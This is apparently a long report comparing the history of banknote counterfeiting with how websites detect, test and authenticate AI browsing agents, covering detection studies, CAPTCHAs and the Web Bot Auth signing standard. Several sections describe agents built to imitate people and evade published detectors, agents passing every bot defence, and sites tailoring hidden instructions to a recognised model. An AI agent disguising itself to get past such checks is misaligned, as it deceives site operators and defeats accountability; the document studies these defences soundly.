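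Some evidence suggests that neither uniform notes nor police would have been enough alone. New England's banks had paid for many arrests, but the variety of note designs still caused confusion. The greenbacks had a common design, but for their first three years no national agency was dedicated to protecting them, and forgers soon copied them on a large scale. The bankers' association noted that forgers had a strong incentive to switch from state notes to federal ones. However, this happened during the Civil War, while the old notes were still circulating, so it is not a clean test of a uniform currency.

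### Was a third of American money false?

Many histories of the period repeat the claim, which Gillian Tett quoted in her column on deepfakes, that between a third and a half of American notes were counterfeit. The National Research Council repeats it as an estimate without saying who made it. Fred Reed, a columnist for *Bank Note Reporter*, traced the claim to Secret Service publications and ultimately to William P. Wood, the agency's first chief. In excerpts in The E-Sylum's *Fred Reed on the Big Lie About Counterfeiting in the U.S* (2011), he accuses Wood of exaggerating the problem he inherited to excuse his failure to solve it.

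Reed is plainly furious with Wood, but we can't work out the true figure from a motive to exaggerate. Wood may not have started the rumour, since Mihm reports contemporary guesses of a tenth, a quarter and a half. Nobody seems to have had a way of counting the fake notes. The 1862 estimate also listed 5,902 kinds of bogus note, but this was a count of designs, so a forgery that fooled one grocer counted as much as one that fooled thousands. Forgers could have copied the notes of nine banks in ten while producing a much smaller share of the money in use.

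If the counterfeit share of American money fell from a third to the present rate of under one in 10,000, it fell more than three-thousandfold. The present rate is based on actual detections, but the older figure has little evidence behind it. Counterfeiting surely fell a great deal, but nobody can say by how much, which matters for anyone who uses money as a model for AI agents.

### Paper, presses and the issuer's records

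Governments also try to keep forgers from getting supplies. American banknote paper has a distinctive look and feel, and the National Archives' *Follow the money* (2013) describes forgers who bleached low-value notes and printed higher values on them. This suggests the paper was hard to obtain or imitate, but it also shows the limit of controlling the supply, because anyone can get the right paper from a genuine $1 note. Today the makers of banknote paper and colour-shifting ink sell mainly to authorised printers. Police can also treat a stock of suspicious paper as a lead. The Reserve Bank of Australia describes a 2016 case in which Chinese police seized more than 600 kilograms of it, enough for an estimated 100 million yuan in fakes.

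Equipment with many honest uses is harder to control. As first drafted, an Australian law against possessing equipment that could make counterfeits would have covered every printing press in the country, and today it might have covered anybody with a desktop printer. Legislators amended it. A ban on possessing counterfeit notes caused similar trouble. In 1927 an Australian judge called it "ridiculous" because it would make a criminal of anyone who handled the evidence in court, and he ruled that a conviction required guilty knowledge. A general-purpose AI model is much more like a desktop printer than a roll of banknote paper, so a ban on owning one that could impersonate a person would cover nearly everybody.

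Issuers have to recognise their own notes and take false ones out of use. Dillistin recounts an 1825 US Supreme Court case about this duty. The Bank of the State of Georgia had accepted 98 of its own notes as fifties and hundreds, then discovered about nineteen days later that someone had altered them from fives and tens. The difference in value came to $6,210. The bank's register listed the number, date and letter of every note it had issued, and 23 of the false hundreds carried letters that no genuine hundred then in circulation had. The court held that a bank was "bound to know its own paper", and the Georgia bank could not recover the money from the bank that had deposited the notes.

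A modern central bank's laboratory has a similar role, though the holder usually bears the loss. Its records are useful because people have one place to send a suspect note. An American merchant in the 1850s might have had to send one to a bank hundreds of miles away, and that bank might not have existed. The operator of a signed AI agent could offer a similar service by recording what its agents sign and answering shops that ask.

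### Police across borders

Forgers can also work in one country and spend the fake money in another. In the 1920s, Hungarian conspirators, including the head of the national police, printed false French francs. France then pressed the League of Nations for a treaty, which led to the 1929 Geneva Convention for the Suppression of Counterfeiting Currency. Countries that joined agreed to punish forgery of foreign money as severely as forgery of their own, and to treat it as grounds for extradition. The convention also covered people who fraudulently made or obtained specialised counterfeiting tools. Each country was to have a central office that investigated counterfeiting, exchanged information directly with its counterparts abroad and sent them specimens of its genuine notes. Interpol later helped coordinate this work.

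Coordination can be a problem within one country too. After the Australian forgeries of 1966, critics called the state police forces' response disjointed. In December 1967, the federal government assigned its own officers to counterfeiting full time, with technical help from the Reserve Bank, and this arrangement continues today. But the forgeries also led to polymer notes, so Australia's later record doesn't isolate the effect of policing either.

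Police seem to achieve most when a few groups produce most of the fakes. Between 1994 and 1998, Stephen Jory and his associates, working in a garage in Essex, made two-thirds of Britain's counterfeit money, some £50 million in £20 notes. Catching them removed a large part of the supply. Online sales make it harder for police to trace counterfeits to their source, because people passing the same type of fake may never have met each other or the manufacturer.

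### Forgers beyond the reach of the law

None of this helps much if a government protects the forger or is the forger. According to Ackermann's *Paper Bullets*, the British advertised counterfeit Continental notes in New York newspapers during the War of Independence, for the price of the paper they were printed on. Their supporters spread the notes through the colonies. The Reserve Bank of Australia thinks this helped to devalue the currency by adding to the supply and by making people doubt the notes they were offered. American courts could punish people who passed the notes, but they could not shut down the press that printed them.

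During the American Civil War, a Philadelphia shopkeeper named Samuel Upham openly sold imitation Confederate money with his name and address printed on it, according to Financial History (2011). The Confederacy could not enforce its laws against him in Philadelphia, just as Britain could not arrest the Germans who forged its pounds in the Second World War.

The best-known modern example is the "superdollar", a very close copy of the American $100 note discovered around 1989. Its makers used intaglio printing and paper similar to the genuine paper. American officials blamed North Korea, which denied it, and American prosecutors could not raid a North Korean printing works. But the United States could redesign the note and pressure intermediaries that needed access to its financial system. In 2005 the US Treasury acted against Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau that it accused of helping North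 Korea circulate counterfeit money. If a foreign operator runs deceptive AI agents from a country that will not cooperate, payment companies and hosting firms may be easier to pressure than the operator.

Somalia had no government for two decades after 1991, so it had no working issuer or police force to protect its currency. People could easily tell the imported counterfeits from official shillings, but they needed something to trade with and accepted both at the same value. Eventually about 95% of the local currency in circulation was counterfeit, and a note was worth only the few cents it cost to print a new one.

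## Can a website spot an agent that does not declare itself?

Human visitors carry no equivalent of the security features that an issuer puts in banknotes, so a website has to spot undeclared agents by inspection. This depends on the agents being easy to recognise, as Somalia's counterfeit shillings were. As of late 2026, inspection works well on ordinary agents, most of which make little effort to hide, but badly on agents built to behave like people.

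Many websites already have access to tools for spotting undeclared agents. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that most of the million most popular websites use content delivery networks that offer bot detection, though not every site turns it on.

### What a visit reveals

Fingerprinting means recognising software by the traits of its connection, browser or behaviour. Some of these traits reach the server before the page loads. The network address shows whether a visit comes from a home broadband line or a data centre, and reputation services keep lists of addresses with a history of abuse. The browser then opens an encrypted connection by listing the encryption methods it supports. Different programs send different lists, so the list is evidence of which software is connecting, whatever name it gives in its user-agent string. That string arrives next, with other request headers such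 as the preferred language.

Once the page has loaded, a script can read the browser's traits, including the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. No single trait proves much, but the site can check whether the traits are consistent. A browser that is identified as running on Windows but has the fonts of a Linux machine looks suspicious. The script can also record behaviour, such as the gaps between keystrokes, the way the page scrolls and the path of the mouse.

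An agent that runs on its operator's servers may differ from a customer at each of these stages. The agent that buys running shoes is harder to spot because it runs in the woman's own browser, so the shop can examine only a few browser traits and the agent's behaviour.

### What puzzles and proof-of-work still stop

A site can test its visitors instead of watching them passively. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built nine test sites with different defences and a tenth with none. In January and February 2026 they sent in simple scrapers, which download pages without a browser; automation frameworks, which drive a real browser from a script; and six AI agents. Most of the agents had to fill in and submit a form. Several ran with more than one model or in a "stealth" mode, making 16 set-ups in all. The table shows how many got through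 each defence.

| Defence | Scrapers (of 3) | Automation frameworks (of 3) | Agent set-ups (of 16) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A file asking bots to stay away | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Google's reCAPTCHA v3 (scores visitors, no puzzle) | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Anubis proof-of-work | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Cloudflare Turnstile (checks the browser) | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 3 | 3 | 13 |

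Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence, including combinations of several at once.

Proof-of-work makes the visitor's computer solve a small mathematical problem before it can see the page. If the problem takes two seconds, a shopper hardly notices, but a scraper that wants a million pages needs about 23 days of processor time. This can discourage bulk copying, but it doesn't help the site distinguish people from agents, since both use browsers that solve the same problem. An agent's operator already pays for an AI model to read each page, so two more seconds of computing add little to the cost.

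CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to stop bots by telling people from software. Prosopo's CAPTCHA was the most effective defence in the experiment, but some agents failed it for reasons that may be temporary. Browser Use, for example, sometimes found the right button but could not click it. Claude for Chrome refused 20 times to solve the puzzle, citing its safety rules, although one version got through in other attempts.

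Some puzzles are still hard for AI models. *HLL* (2026), a benchmark with ten families of interactive CAPTCHAs, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved an average of 70.4% on pages with distracting content. It solved every puzzle in five of the families but only 22% in the hardest one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.4 on pages without distracting content, and newer models have since replaced both. Designers can still make puzzles that models often fail, but people have to be able to solve them. Even if no AI could solve a puzzle, a correct answer would show only that a person had solved it, and bot operators can pay workers to do that.

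Google Cloud accepts that its challenges must now work against AI as well as simple bots. It is building models for reCAPTCHA that sort traffic into "agentic" and "non-agentic".

### Telling ordinary agents from people

Some agents passed every test, but Fayolle and colleagues could still recognise them afterwards. They trained a classifier to identify the tool behind each visit, or to label the visitor as human. It was right 59.6% of the time using only the network address, 45.4% using only traits of the encrypted connection, 93.1% using only browser traits, and 99.3% using all the layers together.

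Stealth modes often made agents easier to spot. Crawl4AI, an agent for collecting web content, passed reCAPTCHA and Turnstile in its normal mode but failed both in stealth mode. Stealth mode changed some of the browser's traits but not others that should have matched them, and it made the browser report a permission setting that real browsers do not use.

The experiment included only 40 human visits, all from two Linux computers belonging to the researchers. The locally run agents used the same computers, so the classifier could not tell people from those agents by their hardware. However, the experiment did not test the classifier on visits from unfamiliar customers' phones.

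*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used a much larger human sample. Its 56 students booked a flight, shopped and posted on a forum, all on a specially built website. Seven agents then did the same tasks, 1,000 times each. The study measured its classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of each group that a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The classifiers scored 0.82 using browser traits alone and 0.9994 using behaviour alone.

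The agents behaved in obviously different ways from the students. Their mouse pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers travelled across the screen. Several agents pasted blocks of text. Claude for Chrome normally filled in a text box in one step, and when the researchers told it to type, it pressed the keys less than a thousandth of a second apart. People typed slowly and unevenly, and often pressed one key before letting go of the last. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V, the Windows shortcut.

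However, this classifier was tested on the same tasks it was trained on. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a new task, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits brought it back to at least 0.93. The classifier also takes time. The combined version needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy, and behaviour alone needed about three, by which time an agent may already have paid and left a shop's site.

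The researchers also turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it was probably blocking an agent that had identified itself. The comparison with the researchers' own classifier is a little unfair to Cloudflare, since that classifier had been trained on all seven agents and the researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid service. Still, the blocking of Manus fits a pattern in Fayolle and colleagues' results, which suggest that such defences can put honest operators at a disadvantage. The file asking bots to stay away stopped only the scraper whose default settings obeyed it, and one of the agents that failed a CAPTCHA had refused to solve it.

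### Why the two experiments disagree about browser traits

Fayolle and colleagues found browser traits nearly sufficient to identify an agent, while Wang and colleagues called them inadequate on their own. Part of the disagreement arises because the task in both studies was to name the particular agent. Most of the errors in Wang and colleagues' study came from confusing three agents that had run on the same laptops and therefore had the same screens and settings. Those errors would not matter to a shop that only wants to know whether a customer is human. Fayolle and colleagues also examined permission settings and direct signs of automation, which differed a good deal between tools, while Wang and colleagues used a general-purpose fingerprinting library.

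More importantly, neither result shows that browser traits would identify agents on unfamiliar machines. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026), in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, reanalysed Wang and colleagues' data and found that the seven agents had used only seven devices between them. They scored classifiers by how often they would rate a randomly chosen agent visit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance. A classifier using browser and network traits had largely learned to recognise particular computers. It scored 0.98 on devices it had already seen, but 0.62 on new ones. With browser traits alone, the score on new devices was 0.54.

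In both experiments, either a person or an agent also made the whole visit. The woman buying shoes might choose the pair herself and then let the agent pay, so the record would mix her behavior with the agent's. Neither experiment included people using screen readers or tested an agent trained to behave like a person.

### Recognising the model behind an agent

A third experiment tested whether a site could identify the model behind a visitor already known to be an agent. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, ran 14 AI models in the same agent software, on question-answering tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. A script in the page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and their timing, and a classifier used these records to predict the model.

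The classifier's F1 score for the model it recognised best was 96% on one set of tasks. Its average across all models and tasks was about 75%, compared with roughly 7% for guessing. It relied mostly on tempo, such as how long a model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied. It also needed a fairly long visit, as its average score rose from 27% after ten recorded events to 72% after a hundred.

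The traces were specific to each combination of model and agent software. A classifier trained on one agent program did little better than chance on another, though training on both brought the score back to between 74% and 81%. Lugoloobi and colleagues also added random delays between actions. The delays made the original classifier perform worse, but it largely recovered when they retrained it on delayed visits.

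No people took part in the experiment, so it does not show how well such traces would separate agents from humans. A shop that knew the model's name still would not know who is responsible for an order. The name might be more useful to an attacker, because a hostile website that recognises the model could choose hidden instructions that have worked on that model before.

### Agents built to behave like people

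*Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an early study of whether agents can imitate people, found that ordinary phone agents were easy to detect from their touch movements, but that developers could make the agents much more human-like without making them worse at their tasks.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for websites. The researchers first trained four detectors to sort visitors into humans and conventional bots. The weakest classified 39.1% of agent visits as human, although one caught every agent. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the detectors they tested caught all the agents, even when the agent's pointer followed movements recorded from real people. The software controlling the browser still left traces of its own.

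That protection works only while agents use software that leaves those traces. Choudhary and colleagues tested only one set-up. Their human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent did other tasks, so the detectors may have partly learned to tell the tasks apart.

In November 2026, Nilforushan and colleagues reported on an agent designed to look human in its browser and behaviour. AgentShield, a published detector, had flagged all 139 recorded visits by ordinary agents, but it flagged none of the new agent's ten visits. Wang and colleagues' detector also accepted the new agent. On a benchmark of 80 tasks on protected live websites, the agent reached the page 89% of the time, 12 percentage points above the best earlier result.

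The researchers then built a stronger detector that combined browser traits, behaviour and checks for contradictions between them. It caught 150 of 172 automated visits, including every visit where their agent disguised only its browser or only its behaviour. It caught none of the 12 visits where the agent disguised both.

The agent did not imitate people perfectly. When a form revealed a new field, the agent took between 3.3 and 4.2 seconds to respond, while people took between 2.2 and 9 seconds. That narrower range might give the agent away, but the comparison rests on five agent visits and six human ones. The 11 human recordings in this part of the study came from six people, all researchers who had worked on AgentShield. We therefore know that a determined team can get past the published detectors, but we don't know how the agent would do against a company that can also see a customer's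 account history and compare thousands of visits.

### Twenty thousand agents in a million visits

A detector's accuracy in an experiment can be a misleading guide to its performance on a real website, where people may greatly outnumber agents. In a made-up example, a site receives 1,000,000 visits, and undeclared agents make 20,000 (2%) of them. The first detector is about as good as a site could hope for. The second does the same job after agents have become better at imitating people.

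| | Catches 95% of agents, flags 1% of people | Catches 60% of agents, flags 5% of people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agents flagged | 19,000 | 12,000 |
| Agents missed | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| People flagged | 9,800 | 49,000 |
| Agents as a share of all flagged visits | 66% | 20% |

Even the better detector is wrong about one flagged visit in three. The weaker one flags four people for every agent. In general, if agents make up a share *a* of visits, and the detector catches a proportion *t* of agents and wrongly flags a proportion *f* of people, then the share of flagged visits that really are agents is

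*at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *a*, the share of visits made by agents. If agents made 30% of the visits, the weaker detector would flag 180,000 agents and 35,000 people, which a site might find tolerable. Detection could therefore become more useful to some sites as agents become more common, even if the detectors get worse.

A site can wrongly flag fewer people by flagging only the most suspicious visits, but then it will miss more agents. Nilforushan and colleagues' combined detector wrongly flagged 2.58% of the human visits in its test. At that rate, the site in the example would flag about 25,000 people, more than the total number of agents.

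The site's response matters too. Refusing to sell to 49,000 customers would be absurd. Showing them a puzzle might be acceptable if most solved it quickly, but some would give up, and the most capable agents would solve it. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) describes many sites that cannot tell useful agents from harmful traffic and respond with blanket blocks, CAPTCHAs and strict request limits.

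### Why imitators have an advantage

A developer who disguises an agent can test it against a website's detector. If the site blocks the agent, the developer can easily change something and try again, without the risk of arrest that a counterfeiter takes when spending a fake note. Unlike a central bank's laboratory, a website has to act on its suspicions while the visitor is still there, and the developer learns from a block that the disguise failed. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth partly addresses this by sending suspected bots into a maze of AI-generated pages, which wastes their time and may leave their developers less sure of what went wrong.

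People do not adapt in the same way. A central bank can add a hologram when forgers learn to copy its ink, but a shop cannot ask customers to move their mice more distinctively. There is a mathematical limit to what it can do instead. Let *D* measure how much the site's records of human and agent visits differ, from 0 if the two follow identical patterns to 1 if they never overlap. (Statisticians call this the total variation distance.) Then for every possible detector,

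*t* − *f* ≤ *D*.

If imitation reduces *D* to 0.1, any detector that flags 1% of people can catch at most 11% of agents. The site can exceed this limit only by measuring something else on which people and agents still differ, and that works only until imitators learn to copy it too.

Detectors regain some accuracy when their makers obtain examples of the new agents. In Nilforushan and colleagues' tests, detectors trained on older imitations of typing and mouse movements did no better than chance on the new ones. After training on the new imitations, they scored 0.68 for typing and 0.72 for mouse movements, where 0.5 is chance. But the same kind of detector had scored at least 0.998 against the older imitations. A fingerprint database, like the counterfeit detectors that American merchants bought by subscription, is most useful against fakes that somebody has already caught.

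Fayolle and colleagues point out that AI agents cost more to run than simple scrapers, which for now limits very large operations to those with plenty of money. They expect this barrier to weaken as agents get cheaper. A site may also catch an imitator that makes thousands of similar visits, even if no single visit looks suspicious, but an agent that makes only one purchase will be much harder to catch.

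### People who look like software

False positives affect some people more than others. A 1% rate could mean that every customer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrongly flagged on each visit, or that the same 1% of customers are wrongly flagged every time.

Some people ordinarily behave in ways that detectors look for in agents. A blind shopper who uses a keyboard and screen reader may never move the mouse. Someone who dictates can enter a whole sentence at once, as several of Wang and colleagues' agents did. Privacy tools hide or alter browser traits to stop advertisers from tracking people, which can create the same contradictions that exposed agents in stealth mode. A customer who wants to avoid suspicion might have to turn these tools off.

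None of these experiments measured how often this happens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that students are a narrow sample. Nilforushan and colleagues write that their false-positive rate does not cover mobile browsers, privacy extensions or assistive tools. A site that adopted one of these detectors would find out from customer complaints, but the people it locked out might not be able to reach the complaints page.

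Fayolle and colleagues warn that stacking several CAPTCHAs could make a site much harder for legitimate visitors to use. Some people may be unable to solve a puzzle that depends on sight or precise mouse control, even though an agent with a good vision model can.

Some agents are themselves assistive tools. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* includes automated accessibility tools among the useful things web agents make possible. If a man who cannot use a mouse asks an agent to fill in a form, a detector is right to flag the visit as automated, but the site may turn away a customer it wanted.

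## How can an agent prove which company runs it?

An operator that wants sites to recognise its agents can sign their requests. A shop can then check that the sender holds a secret key belonging to a particular web address. If the shop also knows which company controls that address, it knows whom to hold responsible. This works much better than trying to detect agents from whatever their visits reveal. Signing protects operators from impostors, but it does nothing about agents that pass as human.

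The main scheme is Web Bot Auth, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is now standardising. The minutes of the founding meeting in July 2025, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth BOF*, show why websites wanted it. Chris Needham of the BBC reported that bots made 23% of the requests to its website. The BBC tried to identify them, but anyone can fake a user-agent string (the text a bot sends to identify itself), network addresses change often, and many bots run on the same cloud services.

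### Signing a request

Suppose the woman replacing her running shoes now uses an agent that runs on its operator's servers. The procedure comes from Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the IETF's draft standard. The operator makes a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file called a key directory, at a fixed location on its website. Its software then adds three lines, or headers, to each request the agent sends. A simplified order might look like this:

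```
POST /checkout
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: Chrome on a Mac
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=(method, host, path, signature-agent)
                 created=12:00  expires=12:01
                 keyid=k7Qx  tag=web-bot-auth
Signature: sig1=mB4t9...
```

The Signature-Agent line gives the address where the operator publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, its expiry time, and the key used to make it. The last line is the signature. The User-Agent line can still name an ordinary browser, because some pages may not display properly otherwise. The programmer Simon Willison found a ChatGPT agent request of this kind in August 2025.

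When the order arrives, the shop's server:

1. downloads the key directory from agent.example, or uses a recent copy;
2. finds the key that matches the key ID;
3. rebuilds the signed text from the request it actually received;
4. uses the public key to check the signature against that text;
5. checks that the signature has not expired and, if the shop keeps the necessary records, that nobody has used it before.

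The shop and the operator don't need to have been in contact before. The encrypted connection to agent.example confirms that the keys came from there. If the directory is offline, the shop may not be able to check the signature. Meunier and Major recommend treating this differently from a failed check, since an outage is not evidence of fraud.

### Copying the name or the whole request

An impostor can copy the Signature-Agent line as easily as a user-agent string. But the shop will then download the real operator's keys, and the impostor's signature will not match any of them. The impostor could publish a key on another website and sign with that key, but the shop would see that website's address, not the operator's.

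An impostor can still fool a carelessly built checker. Suppose a shop has downloaded the impostor's key from the impostor's own site and files keys only by ID. The impostor then sends a request that names agent.example but gives the ID of its own key. The shop finds that key in its files, the signature passes, and the shop credits the request to agent.example without contacting that site. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and the key together.

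Copying an entire signed request and sending it again is called a replay. Unlike a forged banknote, the copy is identical to the original. A dishonest shop can't replay the woman's order at a rival shop, because the signature covers the name of the shop she was using. But someone who found the request in a leaked server log could send it to the same shop again until it expired.

The damage a thief could do with a stolen signature depends on what the signature covers. The draft lets operators sign little more than the site's name and the Signature-Agent line, so a thief could reuse such a signature for any page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. The ChatGPT agent request that Willison published was safer because its signature also covered the method and the page, and expired after an hour.

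Even that signature would not protect the price of an order unless the operator also signed a digest, a short code computed from the body of the request, where order details are usually sent. Without the digest, somebody could change £90 to £900 and the signature would still be valid. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and computing one would slow down agents that send large files.

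A site can prevent replays by requiring each request to carry a nonce, a single-use random number, and rejecting any number it has seen before. However, Singh (2026) reported in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* that none of the checking services observed did this. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, instead recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.

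### An unfinished standard already in use

The IETF working group's charter page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set deadlines of April 2026 for sending the technical specifications to the committee that approves standards and August for operational guidance. The group missed the April deadline. It did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft as an official working document until 1 September 2026, and had not yet sent it for approval. The page lists no document for the August deadline. Disagreement about the scheme's purpose probably contributed to the delay. At a meeting in November 2025, so many participants questioned what problem it was meant to solve that the chairs skipped the detailed proposals, according to the IETF's minutes (2025).

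Several large companies sign requests anyway. OpenAI does so for ChatGPT agent and, according to its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, for the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. Amazon announced a preview of signing for AgentCore Browser, a service on which customers run their own agents, in *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*. In May 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Google published instructions for checking its signatures, but its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that it signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent. A site therefore can't yet reject every unsigned request in Google-Agent's name as a fake, just as an Australian shop can't refuse every old hundred-dollar note. It has to check unsigned requests against Google's published list of network addresses.

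Most of the known checkers are companies that protect or host other companies' websites, including Cloudflare, Akamai, Vercel and Amazon. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes a service that checks the signature and then lets each customer decide whether to allow, delay, challenge or block the agent. Such rules can be specific, as in Amazon's example of suppliers that let a financial company's agents make 100 requests a minute but not open accounts.

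Few agents signed their requests in early 2026. Of the 30 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only ChatGPT agent did, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. The count was low partly because the sample included business agents that reach the web through other companies' search tools, and because Google had not yet published its instructions. The software is also still inconsistent. In July 2026, Singh found that at least one major checker rejected the format the draft specified for the Signature-Agent line, so an operator that followed the draft exactly could still be turned away.

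### Agent cards and registries

A key directory gives the shop an address and some keys, but doesn't describe what the agent is for. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose that operators also publish an agent card, a file that can include the agent's name, its purpose, a contact address and the number of requests a site should expect. It can also state whether the agent acts on a user's request or crawls the web by itself. If a badly configured agent overloaded the shop's server, the shop could write to the operator as well as block the traffic.

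In this proposal, a registry is a list of the addresses of such cards. Anyone can publish a registry, even as a file on the code-sharing site GitHub, and each website can choose which ones to use. But operators write their own cards, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn that someone may list someone else's details. A signature can show which key holder published a card, but not that the card's stated purpose is true. A registry is a useful guide to good operators only if its publisher investigates them and refuses bribes, unlike some publishers of counterfeit detectors, who were bribed by the Litchfield Bank.

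Cloudflare already runs a reviewed list of this kind. It distinguishes bots that work for one company from "signed agents", which work for individual users. The public entry for OpenAI's agent, *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, gives the operator's name, the location of the agent's keys, and a note that end users can control the agent.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a particular address signed certain parts of the request. The shop needs other evidence to connect the address with a company. Most shops could find out which address OpenAI uses, but they may know nothing about a three-person start-up. A fraudster can also register an address one letter away from a famous company's.

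Meunier and Major's scheme does not ensure good behaviour. An operator whose address has a bad reputation can abandon it for a new one, and the scheme does not try to prevent this. It is meant for honest operators that want sites to recognise them on later visits.

A signature also doesn't show that the user agreed to the purchase. The shop would need a record that the user delegated the purchase to the agent, and the draft leaves delegation to other standards.

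The signature may not identify the agent's operator. Singh describes hosting companies that sign everything their customers' agents send. A shop would then know which hosting company to complain to, but not which customer's agent had caused the trouble. Amazon's service can avoid this problem because a customer can have its own key directory.

### Is an AI model acting at all?

An ordinary script can also sign requests if it has the key. This matters to services built for agents because a script can submit thousands of junk requests for almost nothing, while an agent's operator pays for an AI model to read each page and decide what to do. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) therefore looked for evidence that a visitor is using a language model, in effect reversing the purpose of a CAPTCHA.

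The test gives the visitor an invented report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words and a question about it. To make each test, the service's software fills a secret template with random names and values. It then calculates the answer from those values, so it doesn't need an AI model to mark the reply.

Eight language models each attempted the same 100 questions. They answered 96.5% correctly overall, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. Two simple text-processing scripts scored 21% and 4%. The models' median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, and their answers used an average of 1,647 tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies usually charge.

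A script that succeeds 21% of the time would get through after about five attempts on average, and each attempt takes only a few thousandths of a second. If the service required three correct answers in a row, and success on one question did not affect the next, the script's chance would fall to about 1%, but a typical model's would also fall to about 90%. The two scripts were also fairly crude. Xu and Li acknowledge that someone who worked out the templates could write a better script, so a service would have to replace the templates periodically. A visitor could also use a model to pass the test and a script for everything afterwards.

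Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents by their behaviour, using 720 visits to a test shop by 12 people and several kinds of bot and agent. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on shopping tasks they had not been trained on. They never classified a person as software, but the final test included only 24 human visits, by four people.

The paper's proposed scoring system partly defeats its own purpose. It gives a visitor full marks for either passing the reading test or presenting a verified signature, even though Xu and Li criticize signatures mainly because a script can use them too.

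### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals an operator's secret key can impersonate its agents perfectly until websites stop accepting the key. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key everywhere at once. The operator can delete the public key from its directory, but websites will keep using their saved copies for a while.

In Meunier and Major's example, a saved copy of the directory lasts a day. If the operator deletes a stolen key at 1 p.m. on Monday, a shop that downloaded the directory five minutes earlier could accept the thief's orders until 12:55 p.m. on Tuesday. Making signatures expire quickly would not help, because the thief can keep making new ones. Singh recommends that copies last only minutes where one directory serves many operators, although websites would then have to download keys more often and would notice sooner if the directory went offline.

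An operator can publish a new key within minutes of discovering a theft, and websites will still recognise the operator because its address stays the same. Even if the replacement took a day, that would be quick compared with the years Australia took to replace its first polymer notes.

### Agents in the user's own browser

If the agent runs in the woman's own browser, the operator can't safely give it the company's secret key, because anyone who installed the software could extract the key and sign as the operator. The operator could give every installation a different key, but websites might use her key to track her. For this reason, Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individual people.

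These agents therefore tend to look like ordinary browsers. Six of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* used names resembling Chrome's, connected from home or local network addresses, and did not sign their requests.

The shop learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature alone, as Meunier and Major point out. People's browsers don't sign requests either. A missing signature counts against a visitor only if it claims to come from an operator that always signs. If the shop rejected all other unsigned visitors, it would reject its human customers too. The IETF group's charter explicitly excludes the problem of distinguishing people from bots that don't take part.

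An operator may also have good reason not to sign, since a site may block an agent that identifies itself, as Cloudflare's free controls probably blocked Manus. Signing benefits an honest operator only if enough websites treat signed agents better than disguised ones.

### Who gets to automate the web?

Some engineers fear that signatures will give a few large companies too much control over which bots can use the web. At the November 2025 meeting, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot run by Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, that checks the prices a shop shows anonymous customers. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it different prices. Gillmor expected other bots to keep evading detection anyway, so the scheme would mainly create a "fast lane for well-resourced providers".

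Cloudflare is the obvious candidate for a gatekeeper. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloudflare carries over 16% of the world's internet traffic and since July 2025 has blocked AI crawlers that lack explicit permission. Cloudflare also checks signatures, decides which bots to list as verified, and employs one of the draft standard's two authors. Its default settings could easily matter more to a new operator than any individual shop's decisions.

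Supporters reply that Web Bot Auth lets any website check any operator, because the operator publishes a key on its own site and nobody has to register with Cloudflare or anyone else. They also argue that the existing system is worse for small operators. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) explains that websites often judge bots by their network addresses. A small operator that rents its servers may inherit a previous tenant's bad reputation, and it loses its own good reputation when it moves to new servers. Signing its requests could let it keep that reputation.

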